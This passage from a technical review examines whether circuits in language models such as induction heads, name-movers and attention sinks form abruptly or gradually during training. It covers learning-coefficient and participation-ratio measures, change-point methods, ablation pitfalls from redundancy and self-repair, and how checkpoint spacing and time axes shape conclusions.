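| 1 | 0–900 | Predictions based on the current token alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, use of position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

This is a good result for a measure that uses no information about induction heads, and the team found similar divisions with other random seeds. But the boundaries don't show that anything changed abruptly. Stage 4 lasted 8,500 steps, and attention to the previous token rose during both stage 3 and stage 4. Any smooth curve that rises and then falls is level at its peak, so this method would also place a boundary at the peak of such a curve.

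Other measurements from the same run show that during stage 2, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same parts of the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. The overlap supports gradual preparation, but it doesn't show that the circuit already influenced predictions.

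The LLC fell during stage 3. Neither the Bayesian example nor learning by a series of saddle points would predict this, since both describe growing complexity. The LLC also fell for long periods in a second model, trained on linear regression, while that model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. Many weights in its final normalisation step shrank to zero over the same period, which may explain part of the fall. Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem.

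*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. The agent had to find a piece of cheese in a grid, and in about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each change, the shortfall from the best possible reward dropped quickly and the LLC rose, as the theory predicts.

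These are descriptions of finished runs. Barez and colleagues classify such work as developmental interpretability, which is mainly about understanding how abilities develop, and they treat forecasting as a separate aim.

### Measuring one head at a time

An LLC for the whole network can't show which part changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore let the random walk change only one head's weights. They used the same kind of two-layer model, with eight heads per layer.

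The curves for different heads started out similar, then diverged. When the team grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types they had assigned from each head's behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and "multigram" heads that had memorised common token sequences. In layer 2, heads that followed simple rules, such as copying or matching brackets, had lower values than heads that had memorised many sequences.

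The measure also led to testable predictions. Two induction heads ended with nearly identical values on general text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Ablation confirmed that this head mattered more for repeated patterns of punctuation and symbols. The estimates also suggested that multigram heads in layer 1 were losing information about simple sequences while taking on a new role. Interventions then showed that, at about the expected time, a bracket-matching head in layer 2 had come to rely on the layer 1 heads for nested brackets.

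Wang and colleagues caution that the estimator assumes the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. The true LLC of a transformer is also unknown. They trust the ranking of heads more than the estimated values.

### Checking the geometry against a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether this geometry follows an independently identified circuit, the one for bracket matching in Pythia 1B. Using interventions alone, they found that 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs carry out the task. They then measured the geometry of all 144 at each of the 154 public checkpoints.

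At this scale, the usual random walk with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Ji and colleagues instead used small changes that left the predictions nearly intact.

The first measure was total curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises when a component's weights move in random directions. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. The correlation was still 0.50 when the component's own removal effect was replaced with the median for the whole model, so most of the signal came from a trend that the components shared.

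A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. Its correlation with removal effects was 0.47 among the 118 components outside the circuit but 0.09 among the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit components gained influence along directions that were already constrained. The one-direction formula implies that this would barely change the count, because a steeper direction still counts as about ½.

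A flat LLC is weak evidence against gradual reweighting, because the curvature along an existing mechanism's directions could increase greatly while the LLC stayed almost flat. But the study covers only one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, a related estimate ranked components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

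### An early signal in a head's outputs

Another general measure, the participation ratio, describes how many directions a head's outputs occupy. Yongzhong Xu used it in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* to follow heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. Each of 2,000 test sequences contained random tokens with the pattern "A B … A", so an induction head should attend to B from the second A. Xu collected each head's output at the second A and calculated

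$$\text{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the outputs' total squared size that lies along direction $i$. The ratio is 1 if all outputs lie along a single direction and 10 if they are spread equally over ten.

The table tracks head L4·H4 in Pythia 1B, which was the model's most selective induction head at the end of training. Induction selectivity is the head's attention to B divided by the attention B would get if the head attended equally to every position. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit when its selectivity exceeded 50.

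| Training tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 | 48 | 172 |
| 21 | 36 | 151 |
| 300 | 28 | 182 |

The participation ratio rose about tenfold by 0.54 billion tokens, when the head gave B only a fifth of the attention it would get from an even spread. In all ten induction heads that Xu sampled across the three models, the ratio was elevated at or before the checkpoint where the head passed the induction test. The lead in L4·H4 could be anywhere from just over a factor of two to about a factor of 12 in tokens, because there were no measurements between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens.

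The ratio measures how varied a head's outputs are, whatever the head is computing, so an early rise does not show that the induction mechanism was already growing at 0.54 billion tokens. Suppose the information a head takes from each token has two equally strong parts, one identical for every token and one that varies randomly over 100 directions. If the head averages over 250 tokens, the random parts mostly cancel and the ratio is about 1.05. If it attends to a single token, the ratio is 20, whether that token is B, the token just before the second A, or an irrelevant one. The early rise could therefore mean only that the head had stopped averaging.

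The ratio also rose before heads became attention sinks, which mostly attend to the start of the text. It rose two to four checkpoints beforehand in those heads, compared with one or two in induction heads. Because the same signal preceded two very different functions, Xu treats it as a general sign of specialised computation and uses a separate test to identify what a head does.

Researchers could test whether L4·H4 had an early form of the induction mechanism by ablating it at 0.54 billion tokens and measuring the effect on repeated sequences. They could also check whether its outputs already encoded the identity of B in the directions that the finished head uses. If both tests were negative, the early rise would be better described as preparation, or as a sign of an unrelated earlier role.

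### Finding a change point in a smooth curve

Change-point methods estimate the point in training when the typical level of a measurement shifted. They can be applied to almost any measurement, including test scores. But most of them assume that the level is flat before and after the shift, so they can pick out a single point in training even when the change was steady.

A simple version of CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") tries every place to split the series and picks the one with the largest difference between the average before and the average after. On a curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1, every split gives the same difference. Splitting a quarter of the way through gives averages of 0.125 and 0.625, and splitting halfway gives 0.25 and 0.75, both 0.5 apart. Small amounts of noise therefore determine which split it picks. The chosen split tends to be near one of the ends, because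 one of the averages there is based on only a few checkpoints. If a smooth rise slows down over time, CUSUM picks an early split, and if the rise speeds up, it picks a late one.

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) used this version to study when a small language model began to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They trained the model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 types of sentence pair. For 24 types, the model came to prefer the ungrammatical sentences early and usually kept doing so. The run lasted 30,800 iterations, and most of the CUSUM dates are at or before iteration 2,300 or at or after 20,000. Smooth curves would also produce dates near the two ends of the run, so the dates are not good evidence of sudden learning.

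A second method often gave different dates from CUSUM. For one type of question, CUSUM put the change at iteration 350 and the other method put it at 9,750. For the nine types that the model learned late, the average dates were about 20,400 and 7,000, respectively. Manna and colleagues relied on CUSUM because it separated their categories more clearly, but this doesn't show that its dates were more accurate. Their finding that many errors appeared early and persisted doesn't depend on exact dates, because they compared the first and last 30% of checkpoints.

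PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) can find several change points at once. In its common form, it divides the series into segments, sums the squared distances of the points from their segment's average, and adds a fixed penalty for each change point. Suppose a measure rises from 0 to 18 over 19 checkpoints, one unit at a time.

| Description of the series | Squared error |
|---|---|
| One constant level | 570 |
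| Two levels | 142.5 |
| Three levels | 63 |
| Four levels | 35 |
| Straight line | 0 |

PELT would report two change points with a penalty of 50, one with a penalty of 100, and none only with a penalty above 427.5. The straight line describes the data perfectly, but it is not among the fits that PELT compares.

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) applied PELT to 19 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models. It measured how steeply the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity rose from one layer to the next. Rahbar had predicted that this steepness would jump when induction heads form, at about step 2,000. Instead, PELT found a change at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter model and none in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

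Step 256 is the tenth of the 19 checkpoints and one of the two places where PELT would put a single change point on a steady ramp. The actual series was far from a ramp. It averaged 39.6 before step 256 and 66.0 from then on, but a single value near 300, at step 1,000, accounts for most of the difference. Rahbar considers that value a likely artefact of curve fitting. Without it, the other nine checkpoints from step 256 onward average about 40, almost the same as before. The series is therefore weak evidence of a lasting shift at step 256.

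Sorting checkpoints into named phases creates the same threshold effect as multiple-choice accuracy. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) assigns a checkpoint to the "working" phase if more than half of the sampled states in its later layers belong to that phase. It also reports a continuous measure that drops sharply between steps 256 and 512, which is better evidence of a fast change than the phase labels are.

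A detected change point is evidence of an abrupt change only if a sudden shift describes the data better than a smooth change. Researchers can test this by fitting a straight line, a step and an S-shaped curve to the same series, with a penalty for extra parameters. Rahbar planned this comparison for curves across layers, but used PELT for the analysis over training. The transition width of the S-shaped curve is $4.39/\beta$, where $\beta$ is its steepness, so the uncertainty in the fitted $\beta$ also gives the uncertainty in the width.

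Artificial smooth curves would be a useful control here, as for POLCA. Their noise should be positively correlated from one checkpoint to the next, as it often is within a training run, because methods that assume independent noise tend to find too many changes.

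## What ablations show when heads share or swap work

Ablation is the most direct way to measure a head's influence, and many arguments for both readings depend on it. But the effect of removing a head depends on how well the rest of the network compensates, and this compensation can change during training. A head can therefore appear to lose influence while its own computation stays the same.

### Two heads with the same job

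Suppose a network must output one of two labels, and heads A and B can each copy the correct label from the prompt. If neither head is active, the network performs at chance.

| Active heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| A only | 98% |
| B only | 98% |
| Both | 100% |

Head A forms first. Until B forms, knocking out A lowers accuracy by 48 points, from 98% to 50%. Once B works too, knocking out A lowers accuracy by only 2 points. A would therefore seem much less important at later checkpoints, although A itself has not changed.

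The timing of this apparent decline would depend entirely on B's formation. A would seem to drop out quickly if B formed in a short stretch of training, but if B formed slowly, A would seem to fade slowly, as if influence were gradually shifting from one mechanism to another.

Keep-only ablation switches off B instead and compares A's accuracy with the 50% baseline. A scores 48 points above baseline both before and after B forms. Once B has formed, it also scores 48, so the two scores add up to 96, although the heads together raise accuracy by only 50 points. One way to divide those 50 points is the Shapley value, which averages each head's contribution over both orders of removal. Removing A first lowers accuracy by 2 points, and then removing B lowers it by 48. The opposite order swaps these figures, so each head gets 25.

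| Measure of A's importance | Before B forms | After B forms |
|---|---|---|
| Knock-out | 48 | 2 |
| Keep-only | 48 | 48 |
| Average over both orders | 48 | 25 |

Keep-only ablation is the only measure that shows A stayed the same. The average divides credit fairly at any one checkpoint, but A's share also falls when B forms. Since A and B carry out the same mechanism, that mechanism's influence is the drop in performance when both are removed, which is 48 points before B forms and 50 afterward.

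Part of the problem is the accuracy scale. Suppose each head adds 3.9 points to the correct label's lead over the other label in the network's output scores. The probability of the correct label is then 50% with neither head, 98% with one and 99.96% with both, much like the accuracies above. But knocking out A reduces the lead by 3.9 points at every checkpoint, so researchers who record the lead would not conclude that A had faded.

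Singh and colleagues found a very similar case in the two-layer network they used for clamping. All eight heads in its second layer became induction heads to some degree. Knocking out the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and knocking out any other head had almost no visible effect. Yet the strongest head reached about 98% accuracy with every other layer 2 head switched off, and some of the other heads also did well by themselves. The researchers warn that knock-outs alone can lead people to dismiss parts of a network that do perform the function.

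The same caution applies to another of their results. They removed what the layer 1 heads contribute directly to the output, while leaving the input to layer 2 unchanged. This hurt performance early in training, but by the end it lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The direct contribution may have disappeared, or the induction heads may have made it redundant.

Keep-only ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can miss heads that work only together. An induction head needs a previous-token head to copy from the prompt, so neither head can do it alone, and knocking out either one breaks the circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes both kinds of case as logic gates. Heads A and B resemble an OR gate, which needs only one working input, while an induction circuit resembles an AND gate, which needs both. The paper proves that damaging parts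 of a working network cannot recover a complete OR gate, and that restoring parts of a damaged network cannot recover a complete AND gate. Singh and colleagues avoided the second problem by switching off only layer 2 heads, which left the previous-token heads in layer 1 working.

### Self-repair

In the example, head B does the same thing whether or not head A is active. In real networks, removing one component often changes what others contribute, which can partly restore the original behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair. Self-repair can hide a head's importance even when researchers measure output scores instead of accuracy.

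*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a task in which GPT-2 small should complete a sentence about John and Mary with "Mary". Three name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output. The correct name normally leads by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name-movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

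To find backups, the team measured the effect of removing each head, first in the intact network and then with the three name-movers already removed. They ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When the team fixed the identified heads at their original outputs, removing the name-movers reduced the lead sharply, which is good evidence that those heads perform the repair.

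Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in any measurement of single heads in the intact network. During training, a backup could therefore form unnoticed long before it takes over. A researcher who knocked out one head at a time at each checkpoint would then date the backup's appearance to when the older head declined, and could mistake slow preparation for abrupt replacement.

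The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already there in the intact network. On their account, some components constantly push against an earlier component's signal, and removing the signal releases that opposition. They describe a component's contribution to the correct answer as

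$$E(\lambda) = o + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the earlier signal, $o$ is the contribution when that signal is absent, and $\gamma$ is the component's response to it. A $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a "counterweight".

They tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. The 81 components they tested were downstream of the main signal, and most were chosen because their weights favour or suppress words about truth. Of these 81, 68 responded reliably to changes in $\lambda$, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the names task fitted the formula, and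 all seven were counterweights.

The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. A component with $o = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ contributes nothing in the intact network and 1 when the signal disappears. It would look like a dormant backup, but its output changes smoothly with the signal. Measuring the output at several signal strengths could distinguish this smooth response from a true switch.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both release and growing compensation in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. As ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, were removed one at a time, copy suppression weakened almost to zero and the net response of backup components grew.

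Ahmad and colleagues also point out that common ablation methods change a signal by different amounts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Replacing it with the average, 4, removes the information about truth, so $\lambda$ is 0. Setting it to zero pushes it far past the value for false statements, so $\lambda$ is −4. If the activations at a later checkpoint are 5 and 1, setting the neuron to zero gives a $\lambda$ of −1.5. Zeroing the same neuron therefore changes the signal by a different amount at each checkpoint, and the effect can change even if the neuron's role has not.

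### Roles that pass from head to head

Redundancy and self-repair let heads change roles without much effect on behaviour. Tigges and colleagues followed this turnover over 300 billion tokens of Pythia training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Thursday" after "Wednesday", lost that role near the end of training while another head became a stronger successor head.

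To find out whether the algorithm changed too, the team used path patching. This method changes the output of one group of heads but lets the change affect the answer only through a chosen second group. It therefore tests a step in the computation, whichever heads happen to carry it out. For the names task, the steps were:

1. Induction heads, and in most models duplicate-token heads, detect that a name has appeared before.
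2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-movers away from the repeated name.
3. Name-movers copy the correct name, while copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

Tigges and colleagues scored each step of the circuit by dividing the effect of ablating the proposed heads by the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced that step. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the circuit's last step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores stayed fairly stable after the circuit formed, even as individual heads changed roles.

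This is good evidence that the main algorithm persisted, but with a score of 60%, another algorithm could still have gained or lost some influence. The researchers worked out the algorithm's steps from the final checkpoint, so the test was better suited to finding that algorithm at earlier checkpoints than to finding a different one. The test covered only one task and one family of models. The researchers suggest that self-repair may have kept performance steady, but they did not test this.

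Yao, Boguraev and colleagues measured a handover between heads more directly in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). Their task required a model to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia 1B chose correctly for both the singular and plural versions of 99% of phrases by step 2,000, and of 95% at the end of training.

The team scored each head in two ways. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when the team replaces the head's output with its average. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves toward the wrong verb when the team replaces the head's output with its output on a matching phrase whose subject has the opposite number, such as "key" instead of "keys". The table gives the lower of the two scores for each head that led early or late in training.

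| Training step | Head 7 in layer 15 | Head 7 in layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | Below 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The layer 13 head had passed 10% of its final score by step 5,000 and was still below 90% at step 50,000. Its transition width was therefore more than 45,000 steps, almost a third of the run. Gradual reweighting predicts this long overlap, although the head that took over had little measurable role at first.

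The model preferred the correct verb about as strongly at step 2,000 as at the end, so the layer 15 head's contribution fell in absolute terms, not just as a share of a growing total. Keep-only ablation would show whether that head could still produce the preference alone.

Part of the circuit also stayed in place when one head took over from the other. At step 18,000, Yao and colleagues needed 21 neurons at the subject's position to account for at least half of the behaviour. All 21 had been in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the set at the end. Many of the important neurons gradually switched from working through the layer 15 head to working through the layer 13 head. In ten runs of a 410-million-parameter model, the leading head at the end differed from the one at step 2,000 in six runs, and the top three heads changed in all ten.

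### When a head stops looking like an induction head

The set of heads that act as induction heads also changes during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu screened every head at each checkpoint and compared the first set of induction heads with the final set. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia 1B, 0.33 for OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE 1B-7B. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the screening threshold.

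Different histories can produce the same index. A circuit that grows from one head to three without losing any has an index of 0.33, as does a circuit of five heads that loses three and gains one. In OLMo, the circuit gained heads and lost none. The circuits in Pythia and OLMoE lost some of their strongest early heads, including one in OLMoE whose induction selectivity fell from 165 to 3.

A head that fails this screen may still matter, because the screen measures only where the head attends. Xu therefore removed groups of heads and measured how often the model correctly completed repeated sequences of random tokens.

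| Heads removed | Change when the circuit first appeared | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia's former induction heads | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE's former induction heads | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |

Pythia's former induction heads had become attention sinks, and removing them no longer hurt performance. Two of OLMoE's strongest early heads had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. Removing just one of these still lowered performance by 3.1 points, while removing an OLMoE head that had become an attention sink lowered it by only 0.3 points. The heads' new roles therefore explain the difference in ablation effects better than the type of model does.

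Another OLMoE head never passed the induction screen but always detected duplicates. Removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Xu concludes that the model copies partly by detecting duplicates, and that the screen misses this part of the circuit.

By the end of training, the intact models completed only about 4–5% of the sequences correctly, so ablating any group could lower accuracy by at most about 5 points. If a group's effect fell from 10 points to 4, that therefore doesn't show that the group lost more than half of its influence. Scores for the correct token would allow a better comparison. Each model had only one training run, and only OLMoE showed the change from induction to duplicate detection.

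Attention patterns can also suggest that heads are gaining influence when they are not. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) followed a fixed set of "novelty-like" heads through 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B. Their attention increasingly resembled the final pattern, but their role in the tested computations did not grow. A rising pattern score is therefore weak evidence of rising influence unless an intervention confirms it.

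Removing heads both separately and together can help distinguish a head that has stopped contributing from one that others have made redundant. *Start Making Sense(s)* did this at every checkpoint of Pythia-14M for two layer 3 heads that attend to the word that clarifies an ambiguous one. By the last checkpoints, removing one of them affected that layer's representations almost as much as removing both, so the other was adding little even when the first was absent. If the two had been interchangeable, removing both would have had a much larger effect than removing either one alone.

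### Do different runs produce the same heads?

Comparing separate training runs is another way to look at turnover. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained many copies of small GPT-style models from different random starting weights. They matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another copy. They then averaged the similarity scores for these matches across copies, with 1 meaning identical patterns.

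In an eight-layer model, the average stability of heads across runs was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. Applying weight decay separately from the gradient step made heads in the deeper models more consistent across runs, with almost no effect on how well those models predicted text.

These results suggest that a network can reach similar performance with different heads, which makes turnover within a run easier to understand. They don't show that heads changed roles during training, because they come from comparing finished models. They also show why researchers should match heads by what they do before averaging their influence over several runs, rather than averaging by position (e.g. "head 7 in layer 13").

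Best-match scores also depend on how varied the heads in a layer are. If all the heads in a layer are alike, each will have a good match in another copy whatever its role. Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads differed most from one another, so this variety could explain some of their apparent instability. The finding that the residual stream is more stable than the heads could also partly reflect how stability was measured, because they used a different similarity measure for the residual stream.

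They also knocked out individual heads and found that less stable heads tended to matter more in later layers, though the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. Each test removed only one head, so redundancy could have hidden the importance of some more stable heads.

### Heads, algorithms and behaviour

Evidence of replacement at one level is not enough to show replacement at another.

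| Finding | What has changed | What may have stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| New heads | Which heads affect the output | The steps of the computation and the answers |
| A new algorithm | What information the answer depends on, and how the network uses it | The heads and the answers to ordinary prompts |
| New behaviour | The answers or their probabilities | The heads and the available algorithms |

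The Pythia results on names and verbs mainly show new heads. In Singh and colleagues' strategy coopetition, the algorithm changes. Weight splicing traced that change to layer 1, while the layer 2 heads stayed in use. In the gradual version of the Anna Petrova example, the model's top answer changes even though the network has both mechanisms throughout.

A single head can also change faster than the algorithm it helps carry out. In Pythia-160M, one head abruptly stopped acting as a name-mover while the scores for the algorithm stayed steady. The change in that head is therefore little evidence that a new algorithm formed abruptly.

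### Ablations to run at every checkpoint

A useful series would combine several tests on the group of heads that might carry out a mechanism:

1. Run the intact network, then remove the whole group to measure the mechanism's total influence.
2. Knock out each head separately.
3. Keep each head while removing the rest of the group, but leave any heads it depends on in earlier layers.
4. Remove pairs of heads to find those that cover for each other.
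5. Remove the whole group again while holding later components at their original outputs. The difference from the first test estimates self-repair.
6. Remove random heads from the same layers as a control.

Comparing the second and third tests across checkpoints helps explain why a head's apparent importance changed.

| Knock-out cost | Keep-only score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays level | Other heads now cover for this one |
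| Falls | Falls | The head is losing the function |
| Stays level | Falls | The head now depends more on others in the group |

Researchers should search all heads again at each checkpoint, because starting from the final circuit would miss heads that mattered only earlier. The search should include heads whose removal has an effect even if their attention patterns look wrong. To ablate a head, researchers can replace its output with its average over balanced prompts at the same checkpoint, which usually removes a more comparable amount of information than setting the output to zero. They should record differences in output scores as well as accuracy.

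For a group of eight heads, the first four tests require 46 evaluations per checkpoint, or about 7,100 over Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Testing every combination of heads would require 256 per checkpoint, or about 39,400 overall. That is feasible for a small model and would give exact averages over all orders of removal. For larger groups, researchers could sample some of the orders and run the most detailed tests only at checkpoints where knock-out and keep-only results begin to diverge.

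## Checkpoint spacing and the choice of time axis

Researchers can run ablations only on saved checkpoints. If a mechanism has no effect at one checkpoint and its full effect at the next, it could have formed in a single update or grown steadily across the interval. The same rise can also look sudden or gradual depending on the units of the time axis.

### What a jump can show

A jump between neighbouring checkpoints gives an upper limit on how many steps the transition took, but no useful lower limit. For example, if checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and a mechanism's influence rises from 0 at one checkpoint to 1 at the next without ever falling, the rise took at most 1,000 steps but could have taken far fewer.

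| Influence at successive checkpoints | Possible transition width |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 to 1,000 steps |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 to 2,000 steps |
| 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 | 1,000 to 3,000 steps |

A series therefore needs at least two checkpoints partway through a change to show that the change took an appreciable time.

Pythia's checkpoints are usually too far apart to show whether induction heads form abruptly or gradually. From step 1,000 on, they are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so only step 2,000, at about 4.2 billion tokens, falls inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported. A steady rise across the window would be about 68% complete by then. A rise lasting 50 steps could give the same value if step 2,000 fell partway through it.

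That window comes from Anthropic's models, and at least one Pythia model changed earlier. Pythia trains on batches of 1,024 chunks of 2,048 tokens each. For these settings, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted puts the start of the rise at about 820 million tokens, near step 390. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B already had a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, well above the threshold of 50. But the paper's main series has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, so it dates the circuit to 6.3 billion tokens, three times the token count at step 1,000.

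Other studies also use only some of the public checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154. It skips step 2,000, and from step 3,000 its checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart, or about 21 billion tokens. Some other models have public checkpoints that are farther apart than those in Pythia's full set. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the gap is about 4 billion tokens for OLMo 3 7B and about 210 billion for Apertus 8B.

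Widely spaced checkpoints also make coincidences less informative. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that with only 15 checkpoints for their large models, it is less surprising that induction heads and in-context learning seemed to change together. If two unrelated changes were each equally likely to fall in any of the 14 gaps, they would land in the same gap 7% of the time. With the 200 checkpoints of the small models, they would do so 0.5% of the time.

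### Attention sinks on two axes

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counts a head as an attention sink if it gives the first token of a text more than 30 times the attention that token would get if attention were spread evenly, and if this ratio is higher than for five other patterns, such as attending to the previous token. In the 256-token test sequences, this threshold is about 12% of the head's attention.

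*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tracks the share of attention heads that are sinks in three models. Xu calls the rise sharp in OLMo 1B and gradual in the other two. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's percentages but don't appear in the paper.

| Model | Tokens (billions) | Share of heads that are sinks | Xu's description | Points per billion tokens | Points per doubling of tokens |
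|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 | 7.4% to 70.3% | Sharp | 0.43 | 54 |
| Pythia 1B | 6.3 to 80 | 10.9% to 46.1% | Gradual | 0.48 | 10 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 to 104 | 3.5% to 42.2% | Gradual | 0.46 | 16 |

The three models gained sinks at almost the same rate per billion tokens, but OLMo 1B gained them more than five times as fast as Pythia 1B per doubling of tokens. OLMo's rise therefore stands out only when the token axis is logarithmic.

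These rates are averages over long intervals, and the rate at any moment may have been very different. Xu's counts for individual layers partly fill in the Pythia interval. At 21 billion tokens, 38 of the model's 128 heads (30%) were sinks. The share therefore rose by about 1.3 percentage points per billion tokens between 6.3 and 21 billion tokens, three times OLMo's average.

We can compare the models more carefully by their transition widths, if we assume that the shares never fell back between checkpoints. OLMo's final share was 80.9%. Its share passed a tenth of that between 117 and 264 billion tokens, and nine tenths between 264 and 1,350 billion, so the width could be between almost zero and about 1,230 billion tokens. The same reasoning gives Pythia a width of 73 to 299 billion. Either transition could therefore be the narrower one in tokens. But OLMo's width was at most 3.5 doublings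 and Pythia's was at least 3.7, so Xu's ranking of these two models narrowly holds on a log axis.

Pythia's curve is smooth partly because its layers changed at different times. In layer 4, none of the eight heads was a sink at 6.3 billion tokens, and seven were at 21 billion. The share of sinks in that layer rose by about 50 percentage points per doubling of tokens, close to the rate for OLMo as a whole.

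The share of sinks could also jump even if each head's attention shifted slowly, because it counts heads that pass a threshold. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) uses a continuous measure instead:

$$m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,1}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $A_{t,1}$ is the attention from position $t$ to the first token. In a model with the Pythia 410M architecture, this measure also rose sharply in the middle and later layers. Computing it for OLMo 1B would show how much of that model's jump comes from the threshold.

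### Are there checkpoints inside the gap?

OLMo probably has many checkpoints between those at 117 and 264 billion tokens, which Xu describes as adjacent published checkpoints. *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), from the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, lists a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps as "coming soon". Xu's two checkpoints are at steps 56,000 and 126,000, so a 1,000-step schedule would put 69 others between them. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first models in the family, describes a release of more than 500 checkpoints at the same spacing. Anyone repeating the analysis should first check the repository's list of revisions.

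Those checkpoints could largely settle the question. The number of sinks rose by 161 across the gap. A steady rise would add two or three at each successive checkpoint, while an abrupt one would add most of the 161 between two neighbouring checkpoints. Pythia has 34 public checkpoints between steps 3,000 and 38,000, and Xu's analysis used one of them.

Xu says that OLMo 1B and OLMoE trained on the same corpus, DCLM, and attributes their different shapes to architecture. But the model card lists OLMo's training data as Dolma 1.7. If the card is right, the data could also explain the difference.

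### Choosing a clock

Steps count weight updates, so they suit claims about optimisation, such as how long a network takes to leave a saddle point. Tokens suit claims about how much text a model needs to acquire an ability. The choice can change a comparison when batch sizes differ. For example, with larger batches, induction heads formed after more tokens but fewer steps. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both process about 2.1 million tokens per step, so switching from tokens to steps would not change the comparison of their sinks.

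A log axis is useful for comparing changes that happen at very different points in training, and for claims about what each doubling of the data adds. But it makes late changes look sharper. A change that takes 10 billion tokens covers 3.5 doublings if it starts at 1 billion tokens, but only 0.14 if it starts at 100 billion. On a linear plot of a 3-trillion-token run, the same change takes up 0.3% of the width wherever it starts, so it looks like a vertical line whatever its shape.

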